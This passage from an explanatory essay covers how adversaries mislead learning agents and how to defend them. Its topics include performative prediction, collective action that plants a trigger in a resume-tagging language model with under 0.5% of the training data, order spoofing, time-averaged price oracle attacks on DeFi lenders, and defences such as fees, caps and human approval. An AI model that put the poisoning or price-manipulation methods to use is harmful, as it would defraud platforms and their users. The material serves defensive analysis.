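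Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, got around this with no-regret learning, a family of methods whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. They proved that choosing at random among the models such a method has produced is performatively stable, whatever the response, even if it depends on every model the owner has ever deployed. In the spoofing example, the program only needs to train on all rounds so far instead of just the latest. Its estimate is then the average of all past outcomes, which soon stays close to 0.5.

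That theorem is strong, but its benchmark is the single model that best fits, in hindsight, the data the adversary chose to supply. A different policy might have provoked much better data. The guarantee also wouldn't help the stocking program's owner discover that half of a forecast came from a reseller.

Several learners can also provoke data for one another. Suppose two shops stock the same kettle, and each shop's demand rises by 0.5 for every kettle it forecasts itself and by 0.6 for every kettle its rival forecasts, because both advertise. Either shop's forecasts would converge if its rival's stayed fixed. Together, the shops have a sensitivity of 1.1, so their forecasts keep growing. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) showed that under mild assumptions, repeated retraining by all the learners reaches a stable equilibrium, in which each model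 suits the current data. In a Nash equilibrium, no learner could gain even by taking account of how the data would respond to a change in its own model. Narang and colleagues consider the Nash equilibrium more informative, but could find it efficiently only in games with a special structure.

### Who adapts to whom

Theories of gaming usually assume that the designer moves first and everyone else responds. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order depends on who updates faster, with the slower side leading. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write emails that get past it. But if the filter retrains every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the filter adapts to each new batch long before the next one. Sensible spammers therefore ignore the current filter and choose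 the emails that will do best against the filter those emails produce.

Zrnic and colleagues cite a case from ride-hailing. Drivers sometimes logged off together, and the platform's pricing algorithm responded to the shortage by raising fares, after which the drivers logged back on. This was worth doing because the platform responded quickly.

Letting the other side lead can still benefit both. In one model, people can shift their features by up to B units to raise a predicted score. In this example, B = 3 and the true relationship is scaled to a strength of 1.

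| | Model leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| Extra error caused by gaming | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Average gain in predicted score | 0.3 | 0.5 |

People who lead know that the model will learn to give their features less weight if they exaggerate heavily, so they shift by one unit instead of three. If B is 1 or less, the order makes no difference. Zrnic and colleagues note that when the two sides' interests are completely opposed, following is never worse than leading.

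These results measure losses after the faster side has caught up, so they leave out damage done between a change in behaviour and the next retraining. An adversary can do all its damage and make its profit in that interval, as the reseller does by stopping. The results therefore don't show that fast retraining protects against such a saboteur, although they seem to recommend it.

### How small a group can teach a learner

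Besides shifting an average, as in the cases so far, a group can teach a learner a specific association. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) examines how large the group has to be. The researchers were thinking of gig workers who might coordinate to get better treatment from a platform, and they describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial", but the same arithmetic applies to a group with worse motives.

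A fraction α of the people in the data agree to add a signal to their own entries, such as an unusual formatting mark in a resume, and to pair it with a label they want, such as "database administrator". The group succeeds if the trained model then gives that label to anyone who uses the mark. Let ξ be the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal. For a learner that always picks the likeliest label, the success rate is at least

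S(α) ≥ 1 − ξ × (1 − α) / α

The group's marked entries make up α of the data, and everybody else's make up (1 − α) × ξ. If the mark is rare enough outside the group, most marked entries come from the group, however small the group is. (The original paper also covered imperfect learners, and Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues corrected that part of the analysis in 2024.) Rearranging the formula shows what share of the data is enough for 90% success.

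| Ordinary data that already carry the signal | Group that is large enough |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 50% |

The researchers tested this on almost 30,000 resumes from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag each resume with up to ten IT skills. Their signal was a rarely used kind of dash, inserted after every twentieth word. When the group could change both the text and the label, it controlled the model's output with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training resumes, or under 0.5%.

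When the attack could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the resumes that already had the desired label, or 1% to 5% of all the data. Even then, it reliably got the label into the model's list of skills but not to the top. This text-only version is closer to steering, because anyone may use an unusual dash, whereas adding a false label means making a false statement. The attacks also worked better on models that had trained for longer.

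Later work has mostly studied groups that make coordination mistakes or act alongside other groups. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that such mistakes weaken a group so much that it does worse than a group half its size with a quarter of the noise. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) extended the resume experiment to two groups, each planting its own signal. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derived limits on success that each group can compute with only partial knowledge of the others, and confirmed them on synthetic and US Census data. These obstacles matter much less to a single adversary who controls a hundred accounts and has nobody to coordinate with.

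*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) gives groups a way to estimate their chances of success before they alter any data, and implies that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes coordinated users who changed their playlists to steer a music recommender. This had little effect on what it recommended to others, so an operator who watched only overall quality would probably have missed them.

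A natural defence is differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one record. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) analyses collective action against learners trained this way. But the limit applies to individual records, so a group's influence can grow with each record it adds.

### Performative power

The more a model's decisions affect the members of a group, the more the group gains by fooling it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, gives a simple formula for this gain. If promotion by a platform adds β to a seller's revenue, a group with success rate S(α) gains at least S(α) × β per member on average, provided that the signal costs nothing.

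Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of this influence. Let z(u) be a participant's data now, and z_f(u) what it would be if the firm changed its algorithm to f. The firm's performative power is

P = the largest value, over all available f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

This measure is the most that the firm could change its participants, on average, by changing its algorithm. In the researchers' model, a monopoly has the most power, personalised decisions add to it, and two firms offering identical services have none. A firm without this power can do no better than learn from the data as it finds them, while a firm with it can also push people towards behaviour that suits the firm. The researchers call this steering too, though here the platform steers its users.

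An investigator can estimate a lower limit on a platform's influence without understanding the whole market. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a thought experiment in which a shopping-comparison site gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site ranks in the top two results. In an online experiment, moving the first result down the page reduced its clicks by up to 66%. They assume that the effect on the top two results is a fifth smaller. Google could then influence about 30% of the site's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66).

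Performative power measures how much data an agent provokes, which is different from how easily somebody can mislead it. The kettle-pricing program had almost no influence over the market, but the reseller still took $240 from its owner. Greater power amplifies the effect of a false signal. A false order moves the stocking forecast by about one kettle when ε is near zero and by five when ε is 0.8.

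### Does frequent retraining protect an agent?

Retraining is a good defence against mistakes that show up in the agent's own results. If Timber Hill had retrained its robot every week on the profits from its trades, the robot would probably have learned to take the size of a purchase into account. The two Norwegian traders would then have needed a new trick. New tricks are sometimes easy to find. The retrained Go programs, for example, lost to variants of attacks they had learned to beat.

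If a signal is truly ambiguous, retraining limits the damage but does not end it. The trading program that earns 3 cents on a sincere large bid and loses 5 on a false one breaks even when 37.5% of them are false. Spoofers can make every bid false if the program never retrains, but if it does, they have to stay below that share to keep profiting. At 30%, the program earns 0.6 cents per bid instead of 3, and the spoofers continue to profit because the policy is performatively stable, meaning that every retraining returns the same policy.

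Retraining also gives the adversary a reason to bid sincerely for a while, which it wouldn't have against a program that never retrained. The program will keep treating bids as sincere as long as its training data contains no more than three false bids for every five sincere ones, whoever placed the sincere ones. If a false bid earns the adversary 4 cents, it can lose up to 2.4 cents on each sincere bid it places without losing money overall.

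An adversary's influence depends on how much old data the agent keeps as well as how often it retrains. Frequent retraining shortens how long a new trick works. But if the agent also discards its older data, a small group becomes a larger share of what remains. The 125 altered resumes were 0.5% of 25,000, and would have been 5% of 2,500. An owner can reduce this problem by retraining often on a long history, though the agent will then adapt more slowly to genuine changes in the market. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also report that updating after every new piece of data works well when the feedback is weak, while collecting more data between updates converges faster when the feedback is strong.

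An agent that sees outcomes only for the options it chooses may never get the data that would correct some of its mistakes. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends them money, and a shopping agent learns about a kettle only if it buys one. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that retraining can then fail to stabilize, and that the resulting model may be arbitrarily far from one trained on complete data. If a saboteur's product returns have driven the agent away from a good seller, the agent stops buying there and so gets no new evidence to correct its opinion. Occasionally buying from a seller it distrusts would help.

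Even the data an agent does receive may be unrepresentative. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model generalises when people respond to its predictions. In the worst case, the people in the training sample make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false. The paper treats this as a mathematical extreme, but an adversary who supplies much of the sample could try to bring it about.

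The most useful recent results concern data that don't respond to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share a of the data doesn't respond, retraining converges as long as (1 − a) × ε is below γ/β. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that even a small stable signal can overcome strong feedback if the training is suitably adjusted. Suppose 40% of the stocking program's data come from shops where somebody else decides the stock, and average demand there is 10. With an ε of 1.2, the forecast now settles at about 36 instead of growing without limit. With an ε of 0.5, an adversary's extra weekly order moves the forecast by 0.86 kettles instead of two, provided that the adversary can't order from the other shops as well. But the forecast is also less accurate, so the program would stock about 14 kettles in shops that could sell 17.

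## Making false signals expensive

An observation's signal cost is what an adversary must spend or risk to produce it. An adversary who orders extra kettles to mislead a stocking program has to pay for them, but a spoofer who cancels a false bid before it is filled pays nothing. Exchanges, platforms and the owners of agents can sometimes raise the signal cost.

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how cost can make a signal informative. In his example, some job applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but employers can't tell them apart. Education makes nobody more productive, and each unit costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants won't get the qualification, because they would spend 1.5 to gain 1. The more productive ones will,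 because they would spend only 0.75, so employers can rely on it. If employers required only 0.8 units, everyone would qualify, and if they required more than two, nobody would.

A signal is informative only if faking it costs more than it earns, and useful only if honest people can still afford to send it. Placing a bid on an exchange costs almost nothing, whatever the trader's purpose.

### A fee for cancelling

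Without a fee, spoofing pays if the extra profit on the genuine order, q × Δ, is more than the expected loss on the false one, p × Q × ℓ. If the exchange charges c for each cancelled unit, the condition becomes

q × Δ > p × Q × ℓ + (1 − p) × Q × c

In the earlier example, the spoofer gained a cent on each of 50 units by placing a false bid for 450. If p is close to zero, the fee alone has to deter the spoof, so it must be more than 50/450 of a cent, or about $0.0011, per unit of the false bid.

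An honest market maker would pay the same fee. A market maker who earns a cent on each unit filled could cancel only nine units for each one filled before the fee equalled the profit. This is the same as the ratio of the spoofer's false order to the genuine one, because both traders earn a cent per unit. Such a fee can therefore separate spoofers from market makers only if market makers cancel a smaller share of their orders, and they usually cancel a far larger share. The table uses the SEC's 2013 figures for the share of displayed volume that was traded, and assumes that traders cancelled the rest.

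| | Units cancelled per unit filled | Fee per unit filled |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker who just breaks even | 9 | 1 cent |
| American stocks | 30 | 3.4 cents |
| American exchange-traded products | 416 | 46 cents |

A fee per unit also hardly affects a spoofer who uses small orders in a quiet market. Mingran Wang moved the price of Mabuchi's receipts with orders for 100 shares each. He made about $1,270, and the fee for cancelling a hundred of those orders would have been $11.

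### Fees in Milan and Oslo

Exchanges that have tried such fees have charged per order rather than per unit. They have charged only when the number of orders per trade exceeded a set threshold.

| | Milan, April 2012 | Oslo, September 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Free allowance | 100 orders per trade, calculated daily | 70 orders per executed order, calculated monthly |
| Charge above it | €0.01 per order, rising to €0.02 above 500 and €0.025 above 1,000 | 0.05 kroner per order message |
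| Main exemptions | None | Orders left unchanged for over a second; changes that improve the price or quantity |

In *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, Friederich and Payne (2015) compared 51 Italian shares with 51 similar ones from other eurozone countries, over two months on either side of the change. The quantity on offer fell by about 20% at the best Italian prices and by about 30% across the best five price levels. Trades moved prices about 45% more. Spreads didn't change significantly, but turnover fell by around 10%. The quantity on offer also fell across all exchanges combined, so the lost orders hadn't simply moved to rival exchanges.

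The size of the effect is surprising, because the exchange charged no firm more than €1,000 a day. The few firms concerned cut their orders so sharply that the exchange collected almost nothing. Friederich and Payne suspect that these firms were more afraid of provoking the regulator, which had asked for the fee, than of paying it.

Friederich and Payne conclude that much of the lost quantity was genuine, although a supporter of the fee might say that the missing orders were false and that the market was better off without them. Real trades moved the price more once those orders were gone, which shouldn't have happened if nobody could really have traded against them. The finding is disputed because another comparison, with German firms and small Italian ones, detected no meaningful effect on liquidity.

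The Norwegian fee did less damage. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2017), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that liquidity on the Oslo exchange mostly held steady or improved, although spreads for the smallest companies widened from 5.40% to 5.64%. They credit the fee's exemptions for the limited harm. When a market maker raises both its prices, the new bid is exempt because it is an improvement, so no more than half of its changes count toward the allowance. In Canada, which began charging for order messages the same year without such exemptions, spreads widened by 9%.

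The Oslo fee may also have done little harm because it had little effect overall. Across the market, the average number of orders per trade was 17.3 in the months before the announcement and 16.7 after the fee began, a difference that could be due to chance. The average fell more clearly for the largest companies, from 27.8 to 20.3, and members with very high ratios of orders to trades reduced them.

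Neither study measured spoofing, and neither fee would have been much of an obstacle to Michael Coscia. A spoofer's small genuine orders trade often, which keeps the overall ratio of orders to trades low. Coscia placed about 450,000 large orders over tens of thousands of rounds, with at least two trades in each round, so he was probably well within both free allowances. Even if he had paid Milan's top rate on every large order, he would have owed about €11,000 on a profit of $1.4 million.

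### Making orders wait

An exchange can forbid cancellations for a short time after an order arrives, instead of charging for them. This minimum resting time exposes a false bid for longer, which raises p, the chance that somebody trades against it. In the earlier comparison of six Nasdaq stocks, a false bid that stood for five seconds was not profitable in any of them. Oslo's exemption has a similar but milder effect, because a spoofer who waits more than a second before cancelling doesn't use up the allowance but runs a greater risk of a trade.

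A minimum resting time would also expose honest orders for longer. Suppose that out of every hundred quotes a market maker posts, ten trade normally and earn a cent per unit. One other is still standing when news arrives, and a faster trader takes it. The market maker loses five cents per unit on that trade, which leaves five of the ten cents. If a resting time raises the number of quotes taken this way to two in a hundred, the whole profit disappears and the market maker has to quote a wider spread. The European Parliament supported a minimum of half a second in 2012, but lawmakers left it out of the final directive.

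Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed a larger change: replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, held for example every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect orders during each interval, then execute all trades at a single price at which the quantity demanded matched the quantity for sale.

These auctions were meant to end the race for speed, in which a market maker can lose money on an outdated offer by being a microsecond too slow to withdraw it. In an auction, arriving first within the interval brings no advantage. The market maker usually has time to withdraw its offer, and if it doesn't, the traders who want the offer have to bid against each other, which pushes the price towards fair value.

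Auctions alone would do less to prevent spoofing. In this design, the exchange hides orders until the auction ends, then publishes the unfilled ones, so a false bid must go unfilled in one auction before any program can read it. But the spoofer can then withdraw the bid unseen during the next interval, while the target is sending in its order. The exchange could require orders to stay for several auctions. This should cost market makers less than a minimum resting time would in a continuous market, because outdated offers would trade nearer to fair value.

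Auctions also make everyone wait briefly, and one exchange can't easily adopt them alone. Programs would keep reading the order books of rival exchanges that trade continuously, where a spoofer could still place false bids.

### Averaging a price over time

A program that relies on a market price can make the price harder to fake by averaging it. *ACon²* (2022) describes the usual method on a blockchain, which keeps a running total C of the price multiplied by the time it lasted. The time-weighted average between times t₀ and t₁ is

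(C(t₁) − C(t₀)) / (t₁ − t₀)

To raise a 30-minute average by 10%, an adversary must keep the price 10% higher for the whole half hour or 300% higher for one minute, since (29 × 1 + 1 × 4) / 30 = 1.1.

Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, worked out what moving the price costs on a common type of cryptocurrency exchange. Customers there trade with a pool of two assets, and a program sets the price so that the product of the two quantities stays constant. If the pool holds y dollars and the other asset's true value doesn't change, multiplying the price by r costs

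y × (√r + 1/√r − 2)

In a pool with $1 million on the dollar side, raising the price by 10% costs about $2,270. The next table assumes that other traders push the price back to its true value once a minute, so an adversary has to pay again every minute to keep it high.

| Rise in the 30-minute average | Cost of holding the price up throughout | Cost of a single one-minute spike |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $68,000 | $500,000 |
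| 100% | $3.6 million | $3.7 million |
| 200% | $9.3 million | $5.9 million |

Once the price has tripled, each further increase costs less, so spikes become relatively cheaper. Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer (2022), in *TWAP Oracle Attacks*, had already shown that manipulating these averages could cost less than people assumed. They described one attack that needs only one block of transactions, and another in which the adversary works with someone who controls two consecutive blocks. The second attack is orders of magnitude cheaper because nobody else can trade the price back between the two blocks.

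A geometric average, which multiplies prices and takes a root instead of adding them and dividing, gives much less weight to a single spike than an ordinary average does. Raising an ordinary 30-minute average by 20% takes a price rise of about 3,000% in one 12-second block. According to Uniswap, a decentralised exchange that uses geometric averages, the same shift in its average takes a rise of 71,721,000,000,000%. ChainSecurity points out that the required rise is much smaller if the attacker can repeat the manipulation. With ten blocks in the same half hour, a rise of about 1,440% in each would be enough.

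A program can also combine prices from several markets. Suppose ten pools count equally and one holds only $10,000. By Müller and colleagues' formula, an adversary could multiply that pool's price by 31 for about $37,000, which would quadruple the average price but leave the median unchanged. Müller and colleagues recommend weighting each pool in proportion to the money it holds, and proved that no other weights make a median more expensive to manipulate.

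Any average over time lags behind the current price. If a token's price falls from $100 to $60, a 30-minute average is still $86.67 ten minutes later. A program that lends 80% of that value will lend $69 against a token worth $60, and borrowers can profit from this without manipulating anything. A shorter window reduces the lag but makes the average cheaper to manipulate.

### Attacks on averaged prices

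The lending platform Inverse Finance used a time average to price its own token, INV. According to CoinDesk's *DeFi Lender Inverse Finance Exploited for $15.6M* (2022), an attacker withdrew about $3 million on 2 April 2022 from a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, and used it to trade INV in a thin market. The average briefly reached $20,926, and the attacker borrowed $15.6 million against tokens valued at that price.

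*INV Price Manipulation Incident* (Patb, 2022), the company's own account, blames a bug in the size of the averaging window. *ACon²* likewise calls the short window the main cause. The attacker also sent a stream of spam transactions, which stopped other traders from pushing the price back down. An average is expensive to fake only if someone can correct the price during the window.

Averaging prices also needs enough trading to work. In February 2026, the YieldBlox lending pool was using an average price that weighted each trade by its size. Halborn (2026), a security firm, explains that the only market maker for the USTRY token had withdrawn and nobody had traded it for 15 minutes. The attacker used two accounts to trade 0.05 of a token at about $107 per token, a hundred times its real value. This trade, for little more than five dollars, dominated the average, and the attacker then borrowed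 the pool's entire reserves. The pool lost about $10.2 million, although the blockchain's operators froze $7.2 million of it.

Müller and colleagues suggest comparing the cost of distorting a price with the most anyone could gain by doing it. The cost should be far higher. Inverse Finance was lending millions of dollars based on a price that someone could distort with about $3 million, and YieldBlox was lending millions based on a price that almost anyone could afford to distort.

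### One adversary with many accounts

Someone who can pose as many people can cheaply fake many signals that would be expensive to fake as one person. In the resume experiment, fewer than 125 altered entries out of 25,000 were enough to teach a model a false association. At ten cents per account, opening one for each altered entry would cost less than $12.50.

A deposit can cost adversaries much more than it costs honest users. Suppose each account must deposit $100 for a year, and the money could have earned 5% elsewhere. An honest user loses $5. If the platform detects half of all false accounts and keeps their deposits, the adversary loses $55 per account on average, or $6,875 for 125 of them. A deposit therefore comes closer to Spence's condition than a flat fee, which costs everyone the same. But it depends on the platform's ability to detect false accounts, and on its honesty, since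 it profits from every deposit it keeps.

Deposits also keep out people with little money. A seller with two kettles to sell at $24 each would have to put up a $100 deposit, more than twice what the sale would bring in. If the platform wrongly keeps one honest deposit in a hundred, the average cost to honest users rises only from $5 to $6, but the seller whose deposit is kept loses $100.

Identity checks can limit each person to one account without asking for money. They make it harder to invent people, but an adversary can still use a real person's identity, as Mingran Wang did by trading through an account in his wife's name. They also exclude anyone without the right documents and create a record of what each person buys and sells, which somebody could steal or misuse. Cryptographers have designed credentials that prove someone is a distinct person without revealing who they are. These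 protect privacy better, but someone still has to issue them, and people can sell or lend them.

An exchange could also attach a stable pseudonym to each trader's orders, so that programs could learn to give less weight to bids from a trader whose large bids never trade. But this would hurt honest investors who split a large purchase into small orders to avoid raising the price, because rivals could link those orders.

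### Capping the loss

Some false signals will stay cheap to send whatever the platform does, so owners also need to limit how much an agent can lose by acting on one. If an agent can lose at most g on each unit and can trade at most n units before somebody checks, it can't lose more than n × g, however clever the deception is.

The kettle program normally charges $29.99 and never goes below $20, so it can lose at most $9.99 per kettle. If its owner lets it sell only ten at a reduced price before a person confirms the price cut, it can lose at most $99.90. The reseller who listed two kettles at $24 would have gained $60 instead of $240.

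The owner could also make the program wait until a lower price has lasted for two hours. The reseller would then have to keep selling kettles at $24 to anyone who wanted one. If five people an hour bought one, the reseller would sell ten kettles at a loss of $6 each.

| Limits on the program | Reseller's gain | Cost of the false signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | $240 | Up to $12 |
| Two-hour delay | $240 | $60 |
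| Cap of ten kettles | $60 | Up to $12 |
| Both | $60 | $60 |

Neither limit alone would stop the reseller, but together they remove the profit. They also have drawbacks for the owner, since the program will follow genuine price cuts two hours late and may turn away a customer who wants twenty kettles. Mango Markets could likewise have made Eisenberg's scheme unprofitable by lending less against its token than it cost to inflate the token's price.

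A limit on price changes would have protected Timber Hill's robot. In the earlier example, the robot's bid and ask were 0.40 kroner apart, and each small purchase raised both by 0.20. If the robot had stopped after a total rise of 0.40, its bid would have reached only the price the trader had paid for the large lot. He would have made nothing on that lot and lost four kroner on a small purchase. In general, a trader can't profit from buying and then selling back if the robot moves its prices by no more than its spread before a person checks them. But the robot would then quote outdated prices whenever the market really did rise.

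European rules for algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, require such a limit. After a set number of repeated executions, a firm's system must switch the strategy off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Firms must also set maximum order sizes and be able to cancel all their orders at once.

A cap has to cover every route to the loss, including many small transactions and several accounts. The lending platform Venus capped collateral deposits of a token called THE at 14.5 million. Venus Protocol's *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how an attacker got around the cap in March 2026 by exploiting a "donation" mechanism it didn't cover. The attacker deposited 53.2 million tokens, borrowed about $14.9 million, and left the platform with roughly $2 million of debt that nobody would repay. At the same price and lending ratio, 14.5 million tokens would have supported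 a loan of only about $4 million.

### Pauses and human approval

Venus also had a check that rejected suspicious prices. Rekt's *Venus Protocol* reports that this check rejected the rising price of THE for about 37 minutes, until the platform's two price feeds agreed. A pause gives people time to investigate, but if nobody does, an adversary can wait for it to end.

*A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) tested a system that averages the price over time and is designed to suspend the price feed automatically whenever the market price moves too far from that average. In a simulated attack, 50 ether pushed an unprotected price down by 55.56%, to $888.89, while the averaged price stayed close to its original value.

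However, an adversary can trigger such a pause on purpose. If a 10% difference stops all lending, a rival could spend about $2,270 each time to shut down a lender that relies on the $1 million pool. A borrower whose collateral was losing value might also pay for a pause to stop the lender from selling it. A higher threshold makes both tricks more expensive but lets larger distortions through.

Payment companies have begun building spending limits into the tools that shopping agents use. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs a digital mandate that sets out what an agent may buy. If the user won't be present for the purchase, the mandate can include a price limit and other conditions. That same month, OpenAI and Stripe introduced a rival system that gives the agent a payment token valid only for one seller and up to a set amount.

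These systems limit how much an agent can spend and provide evidence of what its user authorised, but they don't assess whether a purchase is a good one. A popularity claim made GPT-4o willing to pay $17 more on a $130 price, which a user's $150 limit for headphones would still have allowed. Limits on single purchases also need to be combined with a limit on total spending, because an agent that can spend $50 at a time without asking could otherwise lose any amount through repeated purchases.

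The agent can ask a person to approve larger purchases. The person may notice something the agent overlooked, for example that only two kettles were on offer. But if the agent passes on only the price and a best-seller badge, the person sees the same misleading signal and may well approve. Approval also works badly when agents ask for it constantly, because people stop reading the requests. Suppose each review costs $2 of somebody's time, one purchase in a hundred is a mistake, and the reviewer catches half of the mistakes. A review is then worth its cost only if a mistake would lose more than $400, so it makes sense to save reviews for large or unusual transactions. A trading program that must respond within a fraction of a second can't wait for approval, so its owner has to rely on limits set in advance.
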